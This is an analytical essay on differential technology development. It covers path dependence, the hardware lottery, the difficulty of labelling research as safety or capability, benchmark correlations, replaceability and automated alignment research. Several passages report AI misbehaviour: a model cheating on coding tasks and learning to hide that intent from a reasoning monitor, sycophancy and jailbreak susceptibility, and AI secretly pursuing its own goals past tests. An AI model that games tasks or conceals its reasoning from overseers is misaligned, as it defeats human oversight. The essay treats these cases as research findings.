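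A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms tended to continue with dirty technology if they had a history of dirty patents or if their inventors worked in places where others were doing dirty research. In a simulation, a lasting 40% rise in fuel prices led the accumulated stock of clean inventions to overtake the dirty stock after about fifteen years. The simulation assumes that past relationships would continue to hold, and patents measure invention rather than which cars are on the road. Still, this is stronger evidence than a single case study of keyboards because it compares thousands of inventors under different incentives. The study found that past research influenced the direction of later research, and that a policy raising fuel prices enough could overcome that influence.

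### The hardware lottery

Something similar may have happened in AI. Sara Hooker argued in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had worked out the main ingredients of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but these networks need enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which ordinary processors did poorly. Graphics processors, which eventually did them well, were developed for video games. Hooker notes that a 2012 project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, among other things, and that work a year later did a similar job with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics processors.

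Her account changes how the dispute between principled and messy AI looks. If she is right, mainstream researchers favoured learned systems partly because gamers' demand for better graphics had made suitable chips cheap. If chips suited to other methods had been cheap instead, those methods might have received more attention and improved faster, but they would not necessarily have been safer or caught up with learned systems.

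Later work supports part of her argument. In "The Grand Illusion" (2023), Fraser Mince, Hooker and colleagues moved popular machine-learning frameworks to hardware they weren't mainly written for. Some frameworks lost more than 40% of their key functions, and some functions that still ran became far slower. A researcher with an unusual idea therefore can't simply try it on a different chip. Companies now also design chips around the neural networks that already dominate, which makes it harder to switch to other approaches.

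There are also signs of convergence. Several groups had tried neural networks on graphics processors before the famous successes of 2012, so this step looks like another case of multiple discovery. In 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba as an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and wrote its algorithm to suit the memory of graphics processors. In 2024 they reworked it to make better use of the chips' matrix-multiplication units. Companies have since released models that combine Mamba-style components with transformer layers. These alternative designs survived because researchers adapted them to the hardware, and they have mostly provided the same capability at a different cost. Nobody can observe the ideas that researchers dropped because the chips didn't suit them, so the size of the hardware lottery's effect remains a guess.

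### What kind of default survives

The evidence for a common course is strongest for capabilities. When many people can see that something would be valuable, and those without it lose wars or customers, several groups usually pursue it, and the failure of one makes little difference. Sandberg describes the technological completion conjecture as "in a sense a denial of the path dependency of technology", and observes that studies of path dependence mostly cover short spans of history. The two ideas are compatible if path dependence determines which reactor people build this century while something like the conjecture holds over many centuries. But hardly any of the evidence covers spans that long, so it can't confirm the conjecture.

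The order in which technologies arrive is less settled. Some depend on earlier ones, as a telescope requires clear glass and a telegraph requires electricity. But Sandberg argues that many others develop slowly and independently, so their order is highly contingent. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, which carried epidemics to the Americas. Chinese records describe inoculation against smallpox in 1549, and the practice may be centuries older. Earlier vaccines might have prevented many deaths from those epidemics, even if both technologies were bound to come eventually.

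Designs vary too, and people can be harmed before a safer one arrives. Ascanio Sobrero first made nitroglycerin in 1847. It was powerful but exploded easily, and an accident in 1864 killed Alfred Nobel's younger brother. In 1867 Nobel patented dynamite, which kept most of the power but was safer to handle. Builders and armies would almost certainly have obtained a high explosive whatever Nobel did, but it seems much less certain that the safer version had to take twenty years to arrive.

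This leaves room for a modest notion of default. If incentives stay roughly as they are, we can reasonably forecast that somebody will develop a capability that many people want, within a range of dates that may span decades. This forecast casts doubt on a plan that relies on nobody ever developing advanced AI while the rewards for doing so remain large. But the forecast is only about the destination, and paths A and B in the earlier model both lead to deployment, so it cannot make either path the default.

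## Whether research can be sorted into safety and capability

In the earlier model, every unit of work is either capability work or safety work, and paths A and B differ only in when researchers do each kind. That difference has a clear meaning for real research only if we can sort real research the same way. Sometimes this is easy, but well-informed people disagree about whether work on some technologies, and a good deal of AI research, counts as safety or capability.

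### Four kinds of technology

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed four categories of technology in their 2022 preprint *Differential technology development*. Technologies in one category increase risk, and those in the other three reduce it in different ways. Most of the examples below come from the chapter of the same name by Sandberg, one of the preprint's co-authors.

| Category | What it does | Example |
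|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes slow harm or makes a catastrophe possible | Making a dangerous virus spread more easily |
| Safety | Changes a risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at a coal power station |
| Defensive | Lowers the risk without changing the risky technology | Seat belts and airbags |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

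The boundary between safety and defensive technologies is loose. Sandberg counts seat belts as defensive because the basic car stays the same, but we could just as easily call a car with seat belts a modified car. The distinction matters more for deciding who has to cooperate than for deciding what to speed up, where it rarely matters because both kinds reduce risk. A safety technology usually needs the help of whoever owns the dangerous one. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks that require a code. Many officers resented them, and Sandberg cites a report that the military may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

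Three of the categories describe a relation between technologies, so a technology can change category when the technologies around it change. Solar panels, for example, are a substitute only because there is coal and oil power for them to replace. The peer-reviewed version of the preprint, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), explicitly presents the strategy as a way to use interactions between technologies to reduce specific risks.

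### Five hard cases

Nielsen doubts that people can apply such categories reliably to new technologies. He noticed that people often deny that a case is ambiguous, yet some tell him the technology is obviously defensive and others that it is obviously offensive.

A *second-strike capability* is a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, for instance from submarines that the attacker can't find. It can devastate another country, but its purpose is to discourage anyone from using nuclear weapons. Which effect is stronger depends on the country's institutions and military doctrine, its relations with other countries, and how easily it could use the same weapons to attack first.

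Critics of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme argued that a missile shield, though apparently defensive, would make an American first strike more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that stops 90% of incoming warheads. If its rival attacks first with everything, 100 warheads get through, which is still ruinous. If the shielded country attacks first and destroys 95% of the rival's warheads on the ground, the rival can fire only 50 back, and 5 get through. The shield makes little difference to a country that waits for an all-out attack, but it might persuade a reckless government that it could survive starting a war. Against a third country with ten missiles, the same shield would stop nine in a surprise attack, so it protects even an owner that never strikes first. Whether the shield is defensive therefore depends on the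 size of other countries' arsenals.

*Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of technologies that operate only when someone is actually using them for defence. This might work for some technologies, but it wouldn't help with the missile shield, which already does nothing until missiles arrive and could still encourage its owner to attack.

Nielsen's third case is the brain-computer interface, a device that connects a person's nervous system to a computer. Supporters hope it will help people keep up with very capable AI, but it could let a company, a government or a hacker influence what its users think. Nielsen expects that whether the benefits outweigh the risks will depend on choices made during development, such as who owns the device, how secure it is and whether open-source versions exist. If he is right, nobody can correctly label the technology as safety or capability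 before those choices are made, which is when a label would be most useful.

Vaccines are the easiest of the five to classify, and Nielsen thinks they clearly reduce risk overall. Still, their effect depends on who can get them. A government could withhold a vaccine from people it wanted to harm, and a state might be able to carry out a biological attack if it vaccinated its own soldiers first.

The last case is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, which many people consider a possible defence against global warming. The climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could disrupt the Indian monsoon and with it the food supply of a large population. Nielsen points out that Bostrom used geoengineering in 2019 as an example of something not to develop, though Bostrom's advice covered only forms that would let random individuals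 make drastic changes on their own. It did not cover a version that only a large coalition of states could operate, so this disagreement is partly about who would control the technology.

### How labels change

Refrigerants have been in more than one of Sandbrink's categories. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is poisonous, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a substitute technology when they replaced it. Nielsen describes that switch as a case where the market reduced a risk without eliminating it. Scientists later found that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and Sandberg now lists replacements for ozone-depleting substances among his examples of substitutes. The chemicals were the same, but by then people knew more about them and factories had released far more of them.

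Some labels change without any new discovery about the technology. Quantum-resistant encryption offers little extra protection unless someone builds a powerful quantum computer, at which point it may be the only thing that keeps a bank's records private. Sandberg considers the current effort to develop this encryption a clear example of differential development, because people can foresee both the danger and how the protection would work.

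Nielsen wants people to re-evaluate regularly whether a line of work counts as differential development, and to get independent judgements from varied sources. He also suggests historical surveys of technologies whose consequences surprised people, and wonders whether prediction markets could help. He has begun looking for alternative categories that might serve the same purpose with fewer problems. He is worried because funders already use differential development to decide what to support, and a mistaken label could lead them to fund something dangerous.

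One reply is that many decisions involve only clear cases. Nielsen himself has no doubts about flame-retardant building materials or aircraft safety. Sandberg adds that solar power is fairly obviously good on balance and that a new, long-lived environmental poison is fairly obviously bad. He thinks risks are easiest to anticipate when they come from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Risks are also easier to anticipate when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects.

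Sandberg also gives examples of people failing to predict a technology's effects. Hiram Maxim claimed that the machine gun he invented would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used a translation to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg is least confident about general-purpose technologies, whose effects are indirect and mixed. This doubt applies to AI, which is about as general-purpose as a technology can be.

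Mistakes in labelling don't necessarily cancel out when there are many funders. Sandberg observes that a protective project needs only one willing supporter, so it can go ahead even if many funders misjudge it. If ten funders decide independently and each has a 70% chance of wrongly rejecting the project, the chance that at least one supports it is still about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But a harmful project that looks protective also needs only one supporter. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is about 65%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that funders should consult each other before supporting a doubtful case, even if they can safely act alone on a clear one.

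### Safety work that makes AI more useful

Learning from human feedback is the best-known example of AI research that is hard to classify as safety or capability. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked closer to the goal. A second program learned to predict these judgements, and the robot trained on its predictions. Part of the motivation was safety, because programmers often specify the wrong goal when they write it as a formula.

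OpenAI later used the method on language models. In "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was much better at doing what users asked, though it hadn't acquired more knowledge. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out later that year and attracted a huge number of users and a lot of investment. So a method developed partly for safety contributed to capability research by making models more usable and by bringing in money for the next ones.

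Christiano defended the human feedback research in 2023. He argued that simpler methods, such as having models imitate good human answers, would have made them nearly as usable, and that researchers needed practice with human feedback before they could tackle harder alignment problems. His first point is about the baseline, or what would have happened without the research. If companies would have found another way to make chatbots usable within a few months, the research brought investment forward by only that long. Nielsen, however, has argued that some alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up superintelligence and may have been harmful on balance.

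Robustness, a system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those of its training, is just as hard to classify. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and colleagues, 2021) lists it first among four problems for safety researchers, before monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which reduces hazards in deployment. In a 2020 post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch scored ten research areas by how much they help prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He gave robustness to changing conditions 1 out of 10, the same as preference learning, in which systems infer what a person wants. He gave 8 to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, and to work on holding AI developers accountable. He called these scores entirely subjective.

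Critch's main reason is that companies need robust systems before they can sell them, so they will pay for this research anyway, and progress on it mostly lets them deploy sooner. Whether he is right depends on how companies decide when to release a product. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company releases a system as soon as it works 99% of the time, and that reliability starts at 95% and rises by one percentage point a year. The company releases it in year 4. If safety researchers add two points at the start, the company releases an equally reliable system in year 2, which leaves two fewer years to prepare for it.

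But a company might weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose reliability and usefulness both start at 60 points and rise by 5 a year, and the company releases the system when they add up to 140. It then releases the system in year 2, with 70 points for each. If researchers add 10 points of reliability at the start, the release comes in year 1, with 75 points for reliability and 65 for usefulness. The research makes the released system more reliable but also brings the release forward. Real companies are probably somewhere between these two models, and their position between them matters more than whether we call robustness research "safety".

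Critch also sees some value in robustness research for understanding catastrophic risk. If AI systems perform an operation a million times, each one has to be about 99.99994% safe on average for us to be just 55% sure that none goes disastrously wrong. Even after the first thousand succeed, we still need to know whether the rest will go as well when conditions change. Robustness research addresses that question, though the answer would also be useful to a company that wants to sell more software.

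Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term *capabilities externalities* for the improvements in general capability that safety research produces as a side effect. In economics, an externality is an effect on people outside a transaction, such as the effect of a factory's smoke on its neighbors. Similarly, a safety researcher can unintentionally make models more capable, and other people bear some of the resulting risk. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise researchers to prefer work that improves safety with little effect on general capability. Researchers can apply this advice to work that affects both, but they need some way to measure each effect.

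### Comparing safety scores with capability scores

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tried to replace arguments about labels with measurements. They asked whether AI models that do well on safety benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores) are simply the more capable models. If so, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

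They first gave each model a capability score. They collected results on twelve benchmarks covering things like mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put all of them on the same scale. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most:

capability score of a model = w₁ × result on test 1 + w₂ × result on test 2 + … + w₁₂ × result on test 12

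The method calculates the weights *w*, so the researchers don't have to decide which test matters most. Among 26 chat models, the resulting score alone accounted for about 71% of the variation in test results. Meta's Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 4.58, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher result meant a safer model.

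| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
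| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks was 67.5%, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They got broadly similar results when they used training compute instead of the capability score.

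The negative figures are just as important. More capable models were more likely to flatter users and contained more information that could help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues used this to reject the idea that progress in capability improves every kind of safety.

The results also varied within fields. Among tests of *adversarial robustness*, which is resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes, older ones such as ANLI correlated strongly with capability (about 82%), while tests with jailbreaks did not. In machine ethics, a test of moral knowledge correlated with capability, but tests of how models behave did not. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI and a similar test for images may have measured something distinct from capability in earlier models but not in later ones, in which case a benchmark can move from one group to the other over time.

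They also gave reasons why research gets mislabeled. People tend to count a paper as safety research if a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. Companies want to look responsible, and researchers applying for grants describe their work in the funder's preferred terms. The wish to appeal to readers can also lead researchers to say less about existential risk. Hendrycks and a co-author later explained that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of it.

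These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and later work has improved on some of the tests. In 2025, Ren, Mazeika and others introduced MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy, which TruthfulQA had mixed together. They asked a model neutral questions to find out what it seemed to believe, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This supports the original study's criticism of TruthfulQA and shows that researchers can study honesty separately with a well-designed test.

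Other work from 2025 is hard to sort because a technique for raising capability also proved useful for safety. Companies had trained models to reason at length in words before answering, mainly to make them better at mathematics and programming. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a weaker model could often catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading this reasoning. But training that looked like safety work could make cheating harder to detect. When they penalised the stronger model too heavily for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but learned not to reveal its intentions in its reasoning.

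### Why a correlation doesn't make two kinds of research the same

The *Safetywashing* results don't establish that research on moral knowledge or truthfulness is really capability research, because the study compared finished models and didn't measure what a particular piece of research does to one of them. Countries with more cars also tend to have more hospitals, because rich countries can afford both, but building a hospital doesn't put more cars on the road. Similarly, a company with a large budget can afford to train a more capable model and also to spend more on making it safe.

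Ren and colleagues provide a good illustration of the problem themselves. A model is *well calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. A common measure, the Brier score, mixes calibration with accuracy. For a model that always states the same confidence, we can write it as:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

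Lower scores are better. The first part measures calibration, and the second shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The following models are invented.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration part | Accuracy part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| Large | 95% | 80% | 0.023 | 0.160 | 0.183 |
| Small, recalibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

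The large model has the better Brier score even though it is more overconfident than the small one. Comparing their scores mostly measures accuracy, and Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between Brier scores and accuracy in language models. But even though the benchmark tracks capability almost perfectly across models, recalibrating the small model improves its score from 0.250 to 0.240 purely through better calibration, without making it more accurate.

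Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be useful for comparing methods on a single model, but say that researchers have tended to stop using the same model once a benchmark becomes popular, because training a more capable one is an easier way to get a good score. They therefore recommend tests that control for capability by design, such as the calibration part of the Brier score on its own, whose square root had a correlation with accuracy of only about 20%. This is sensible advice about choosing benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the work behind a badly chosen benchmark was capability research.

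A low correlation with capability scores doesn't show that a benchmark is any good, as Ren and colleagues say, and it doesn't show that the research has no effect on capability. A better defence against jailbreaks might leave every capability score unchanged and still persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

The correlations are more useful as a forecast. If a safety property has improved with capability so far, it will probably keep improving as companies build larger models, whether or not safety researchers work on it. Ren and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion and advise researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist or get worse. Their argument depends on the baseline, meaning what other people will do anyway, rather than on the type of research. But a property that improves with capability may still improve too late. If models become dangerous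 at one level of capability and reliably truthful only at a higher one, earlier work on truthfulness would have been valuable despite the strong correlation.

### Judging work by its effect when it arrives

In all of these cases, the label is a rough substitute for asking directly how a piece of work changes the risk, given what else exists at the time.

A program that finds security flaws in software can make people safer or less safe when both attackers and defenders have it. In an invented example, attackers without the program would find 30 flaws a year before anyone fixed them, and the program finds those and 70 more. If defenders can fix 90 of the 100 before anyone exploits them, attackers are left with 10 and people are safer. If defenders can fix only 40, attackers are left with 60, twice as many as before. Whether the program belongs with safety or capability therefore depends on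 how quickly defenders can repair software, which we can't learn by studying the program itself.

The example also shows how an advance in capability can protect against harm. If an AI system that repairs code quickly arrives before the program that finds flaws, it may be the reason the program does more good than harm. If it arrives two years after the program, attackers have two years to exploit the flaws they find.

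The "units of safety work" in the earlier model are therefore a simplification that fits some kinds of research better than others. Flame-retardant materials reduce risk in nearly any circumstances we can reasonably expect, so we can count them as safety work without knowing exactly when they will arrive. We can't do this for robustness research or learning from human feedback, because their effect may be good in one year and bad in another. For such work, a plan to put safety first is incomplete unless it specifies what the research will produce, who will be able to use it, and what other technology they will have by then.

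## How to value a piece of research when the baseline is uncertain

A funder considering research that helps both safety and capability needs a way to weigh the two effects. Researchers often count a project as good if it advances safety more than it advances capability. This simple rule looks like differential progress applied to a single project, but it leaves out how much each advance changes the risk and how soon somebody else would have made it.

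### What the ratio leaves out

The effect of a project on risk has two parts:

change in risk = safety gained × effect of one more unit of safety + capability gained × effect of one more unit of capability

An extra unit of safety normally lowers the risk of catastrophe, while an extra unit of capability often raises it. Suppose a project produces 4 units of safety and 2 of capability, and each unit of safety lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. If each unit of capability raises the risk by 0.4 points, the project lowers it by 1.2 points overall (−2 + 0.8). If each unit of capability raises the risk by 1.5 points, the project raises it by 1 point overall (−2 + 3), even though it produces twice as much safety as capability.

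A project lowers the risk only if its ratio of safety to capability exceeds the harm from a unit of capability divided by the benefit from a unit of safety. If a unit of safety removes 0.5 points of risk, that threshold is 0.8 when a unit of capability adds 0.4 points and 3 when it adds 1.5. There is no reason to expect the threshold to be 1, the value the common rule assumes, partly because safety and capability have no natural units. Halving the size of a unit of safety doubles the ratio without changing the project.

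The harm from advancing capability also depends on how much safety work people would have done in the time it removes. On the even split in the earlier model, one extra unit of capability brings deployment forward by a fifth of a year. Researchers would have done one unit of safety work in that time, and total risk rises by about 0.3 points. On path A, they would have done only a ninth of a unit in the time lost. Total risk hardly changes in that case, because the shorter wait also leaves less time for other catastrophes, which roughly offsets the lost safety work.

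The rule is even worse for ranking projects, because work that adds a tenth of a unit of safety and no capability has an infinite ratio of safety to capability, so it beats almost everything else. Critics worry that the rule will fill the field with harmless work of little use, since a serious solution to alignment may require researchers to think in detail about designs more powerful than today's.

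### When it would have happened anyway

If other people would have produced the same result, a project only changes when that result arrives. *Replaceability* is how readily others would supply a result, and we can measure it by how much later the result would have arrived without the project. We apply the baseline of an action to each part of the project separately, then multiply that part's units by the years gained to get a rough measure in *unit-years*. The table shows this calculation for the project with 4 units of safety and 2 of capability, under two invented baselines.

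| Who would otherwise do the work | Safety part would arrive | Capability part would arrive | Safety gained | Capability gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other research groups | 3 years later | 6 months later | 4 × 3 = 12 unit-years | 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit-year |
| A company | 3 months later | 1 year later | 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit-year | 2 × 1 = 2 unit-years |

Suppose that a unit-year of safety lowers the risk by 0.1 points and a unit-year of capability raises it by 0.2 points. The same work by the researchers then lowers the risk by 1 point if the alternative is other research groups, but raises it by 0.3 points if the alternative is the company.

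A funder can decide without knowing which baseline is right. With these figures, the project lowers the risk on average if there is at least a 23% chance that the alternative is the research groups. It may be much easier to judge whether that chance is above 23% than to estimate it precisely.

Unit-years are a crude measure because some years matter more than others. Suppose a project delivers a safety method in year 5 and others would have delivered it in year 8. If a dangerous system arrives in year 6, the project may prevent a disaster. If the system arrives in year 4, both versions are too late. If it arrives in year 12, both are in time, although researchers may have built something useful on the earlier one. The calculation should also include what the people who would have developed the method do instead. A company that drops its own version may move the researchers working on it to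 other safety work or to capabilities work.

There is a general argument that safety research should do well on this measure. Far more people look for new capabilities than for protections, so another team will probably soon make a similar capability advance, but might not produce a similar safety result for years. If that is right, a project can have a large effect on capability when measured in units but very little when measured in unit-years. The ratio rule misses this difference because it compares the sizes of the effects without considering how soon other people would have produced them.

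The argument is plausible for improvements that many laboratories can see coming, but it is weaker for unusual ideas. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI thinks unconventional research is more likely to speed AI up a lot if it speeds AI up at all, whereas somebody else is more likely to have a mainstream idea a few months or years later. He advises both kinds of researchers to be careful about what they publish. The low rates of independent discovery that Clancy collected also suggest that many results have no quick replacement, although a competitor doesn't need the same idea if a different one does the same job.

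Researchers also have to be consistent about when each benefit would have arrived without their project. If a single discovery provides both the safety and the capability, anyone who rediscovers it also provides both, so the project brings both forward by the same amount of time. The ratio of safety to capability is then the same in unit-years as in units, and replaceability changes only the size of the effect. The dates can differ only if people can get one of the benefits by another route. Christiano relied on such a route when he defended human-feedback research, because he thought simpler methods would have made chatbots nearly as usable.

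People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much an event sped up AI. In 2023, two researchers who debated the effect of ChatGPT's release roughly agreed that it had added about $10 billion to that year's investment in AI, out of a total of perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion. One guessed that the release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The other guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly on the expectation that much of the new money would go directly towards building more general systems. Both relied mostly on intuition.

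### Soares's argument from serial time

Soares thinks most research that advances capability does more harm than good, even when it advances alignment more than capability. He argues that some kinds of alignment research need calendar time, and that adding researchers can't make up for losing it. Many people can do some of the work in parallel, but other work has to happen in sequence because researchers can't begin a step until they have understood the one before. The calendar time such a sequence needs is its *serial time*.

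Soares illustrates this with a toy model of aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. In the model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks a more realistic version is 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The remaining 100 person-years form four pieces that take 25 years each, and adding people can't speed up any of them.

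The four long pieces can be done at the same time, so the whole job needs at least 25 years. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and a project would complete all 900 person-years of shareable work but bring AGI forward by two years. AGI would then arrive in 24 years, before the long pieces were finished. Soares calls this trade "a death sentence". Under the ratio rule, 900 person-years of safety work would presumably justify losing two years, but without the project, 36 people could have done that work in 25 years, before AGI arrived.

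Soares thinks much current alignment research is fairly easy to divide among many people, especially observing how existing systems behave. Work that requires a theory of minds, or the right concepts for thinking about them, is more serial. He compares it to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, which he doubts anyone could have achieved without withdrawing for years to rethink the basic ideas. Technical fields also tend to form around slightly wrong concepts, until a generation that learned those concepts when young replaces them with better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, a five-year rush will be too short, however many people work on it.

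This is also his answer to capability researchers who plan to build an advanced system, stop at the brink and study it. They expect far more people to be working on alignment by then, which he grants for the sake of argument. But he expects only a few calendar years to remain, because other groups will be close behind and the important ideas will probably be public. He is much more favourable to theoretical research like MIRI's, even where it might advance capability, because it contributes more to the serial work and he thinks its researchers are more likely to avoid publishing dangerous results.

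In the model, losing two years stops the serial work from finishing before AGI arrives because there was only one year to spare. If AGI were 40 years away, the work would still finish in time, and if it were 10 years away, the work would be too late even without the loss. But nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 40 years from now. Then there is a 50% chance of having at least 25 years, and bringing AGI forward by two years reduces this to about 43%.

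Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what would happen to the shareable work without the project. Suppose people have a 60% chance of finishing it in time without the project and a 90% chance with it, independently of when AGI arrives. The chance of finishing everything rises from 30% to 39%, so the project is worthwhile. But if the project only raises the chance of finishing the shareable work from 90% to 95%, the chance of finishing everything falls from 45% to about 41%. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on another claim about the baseline, his view that a lack of serial time, not a lack of people, will hold alignment back.

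Several replies to *A note about differential technological development* question how well its model fits. One reader pointed out that the work of building AGI may also divide into serial and shareable parts. If safety researchers contribute only to the shareable part, they may hardly affect when AGI arrives. This argument is weaker if AGI requires no fundamentally new ideas, because little serial capability work would remain and extra people could make AGI arrive sooner.

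Another reader noted that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial, while engineers have often sped up greatly in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Both could be right if the field needs theory first and a lot of engineering later.

Capability work may also help with the serial part. One reply gave the example of interpretability, where researchers can mostly make sense of the filters inside large image-recognition networks but not those inside small networks that learned to read handwritten digits. If understanding networks takes a long sequence of discoveries, researchers may need larger networks before they can make the next one. A project that provides such networks loses some serial time but lets researchers use the rest better.

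Another objection was that the effect on dates could be small compared with other effects. The reader who raised it cared most about the time between people understanding roughly what AGI will consist of and the arrival of strongly superhuman AI. They guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Keeping working systems close to what is technically possible might help lengthen this period. Someone else expected it to be negative, because developers might build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of. A researcher who accepts one of these forecasts could reasonably fund a project that a researcher who accepts the other would oppose.

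### What automated research changes

Soares wrote before AI systems could do much research themselves. If thousands of copies of an AI can work on alignment, work that can be split among them should get done much faster. The effect on work that must be done in sequence is less clear.

In August 2026, Anthropic released *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 to tackle ten known failures, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and posted the result for the others to see. The researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect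 score, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents found an effective method for all ten alignment failures, and that the methods also worked on larger models. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the humans had up to eight hours to devise a method but could not test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

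The low cost may matter more than the comparison with humans. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Excluding the computers that trained the small models, five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one person would earn in eight hours.

This shortens the baseline for some safety research. If a laboratory could have set agents to work on reducing deception on public benchmarks, someone who spends a year looking for a better method may bring the result forward by only a few days. By the earlier calculation, the safety part of that project would be worth a tiny fraction of a unit-year, even if it counted as several units of safety.

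Adding more agents doesn't speed up the work in proportion. Of the methods the agents proposed for the problem of caving in to users, 98% relied on one published technique, so most of the agents were exploring variations on the same idea. When the researchers stopped five agents from reading each other's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This was a single run, so it only suggests that the agents did better by building on earlier attempts, which would make the work partly sequential even though it looks parallel.

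The study also covers only failures that people can already measure. A paper version, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automation is most likely to go wrong in such research. They worry about *fuzzy* tasks, which have no clear test of success, especially those where human judgement is systematically mistaken.

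One such task is deciding how much several pieces of evidence prove together. Suppose that each of three tests has a 10% chance of missing that an AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if all three rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Copies of one model share training and data, so Bowkis and colleagues expect their errors to be more correlated than those of human researchers. They also expect training on human approval to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

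Capability research suffers less from this problem because developers can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again, whereas alignment researchers cannot safely deploy a powerful system to find out whether it is dangerous. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that automated alignment may progress more slowly than capability, since some serious failures may appear only when a model has worked on a task for days. Automation could then produce plenty of measurable safety work while leaving the rest of alignment further behind capability.

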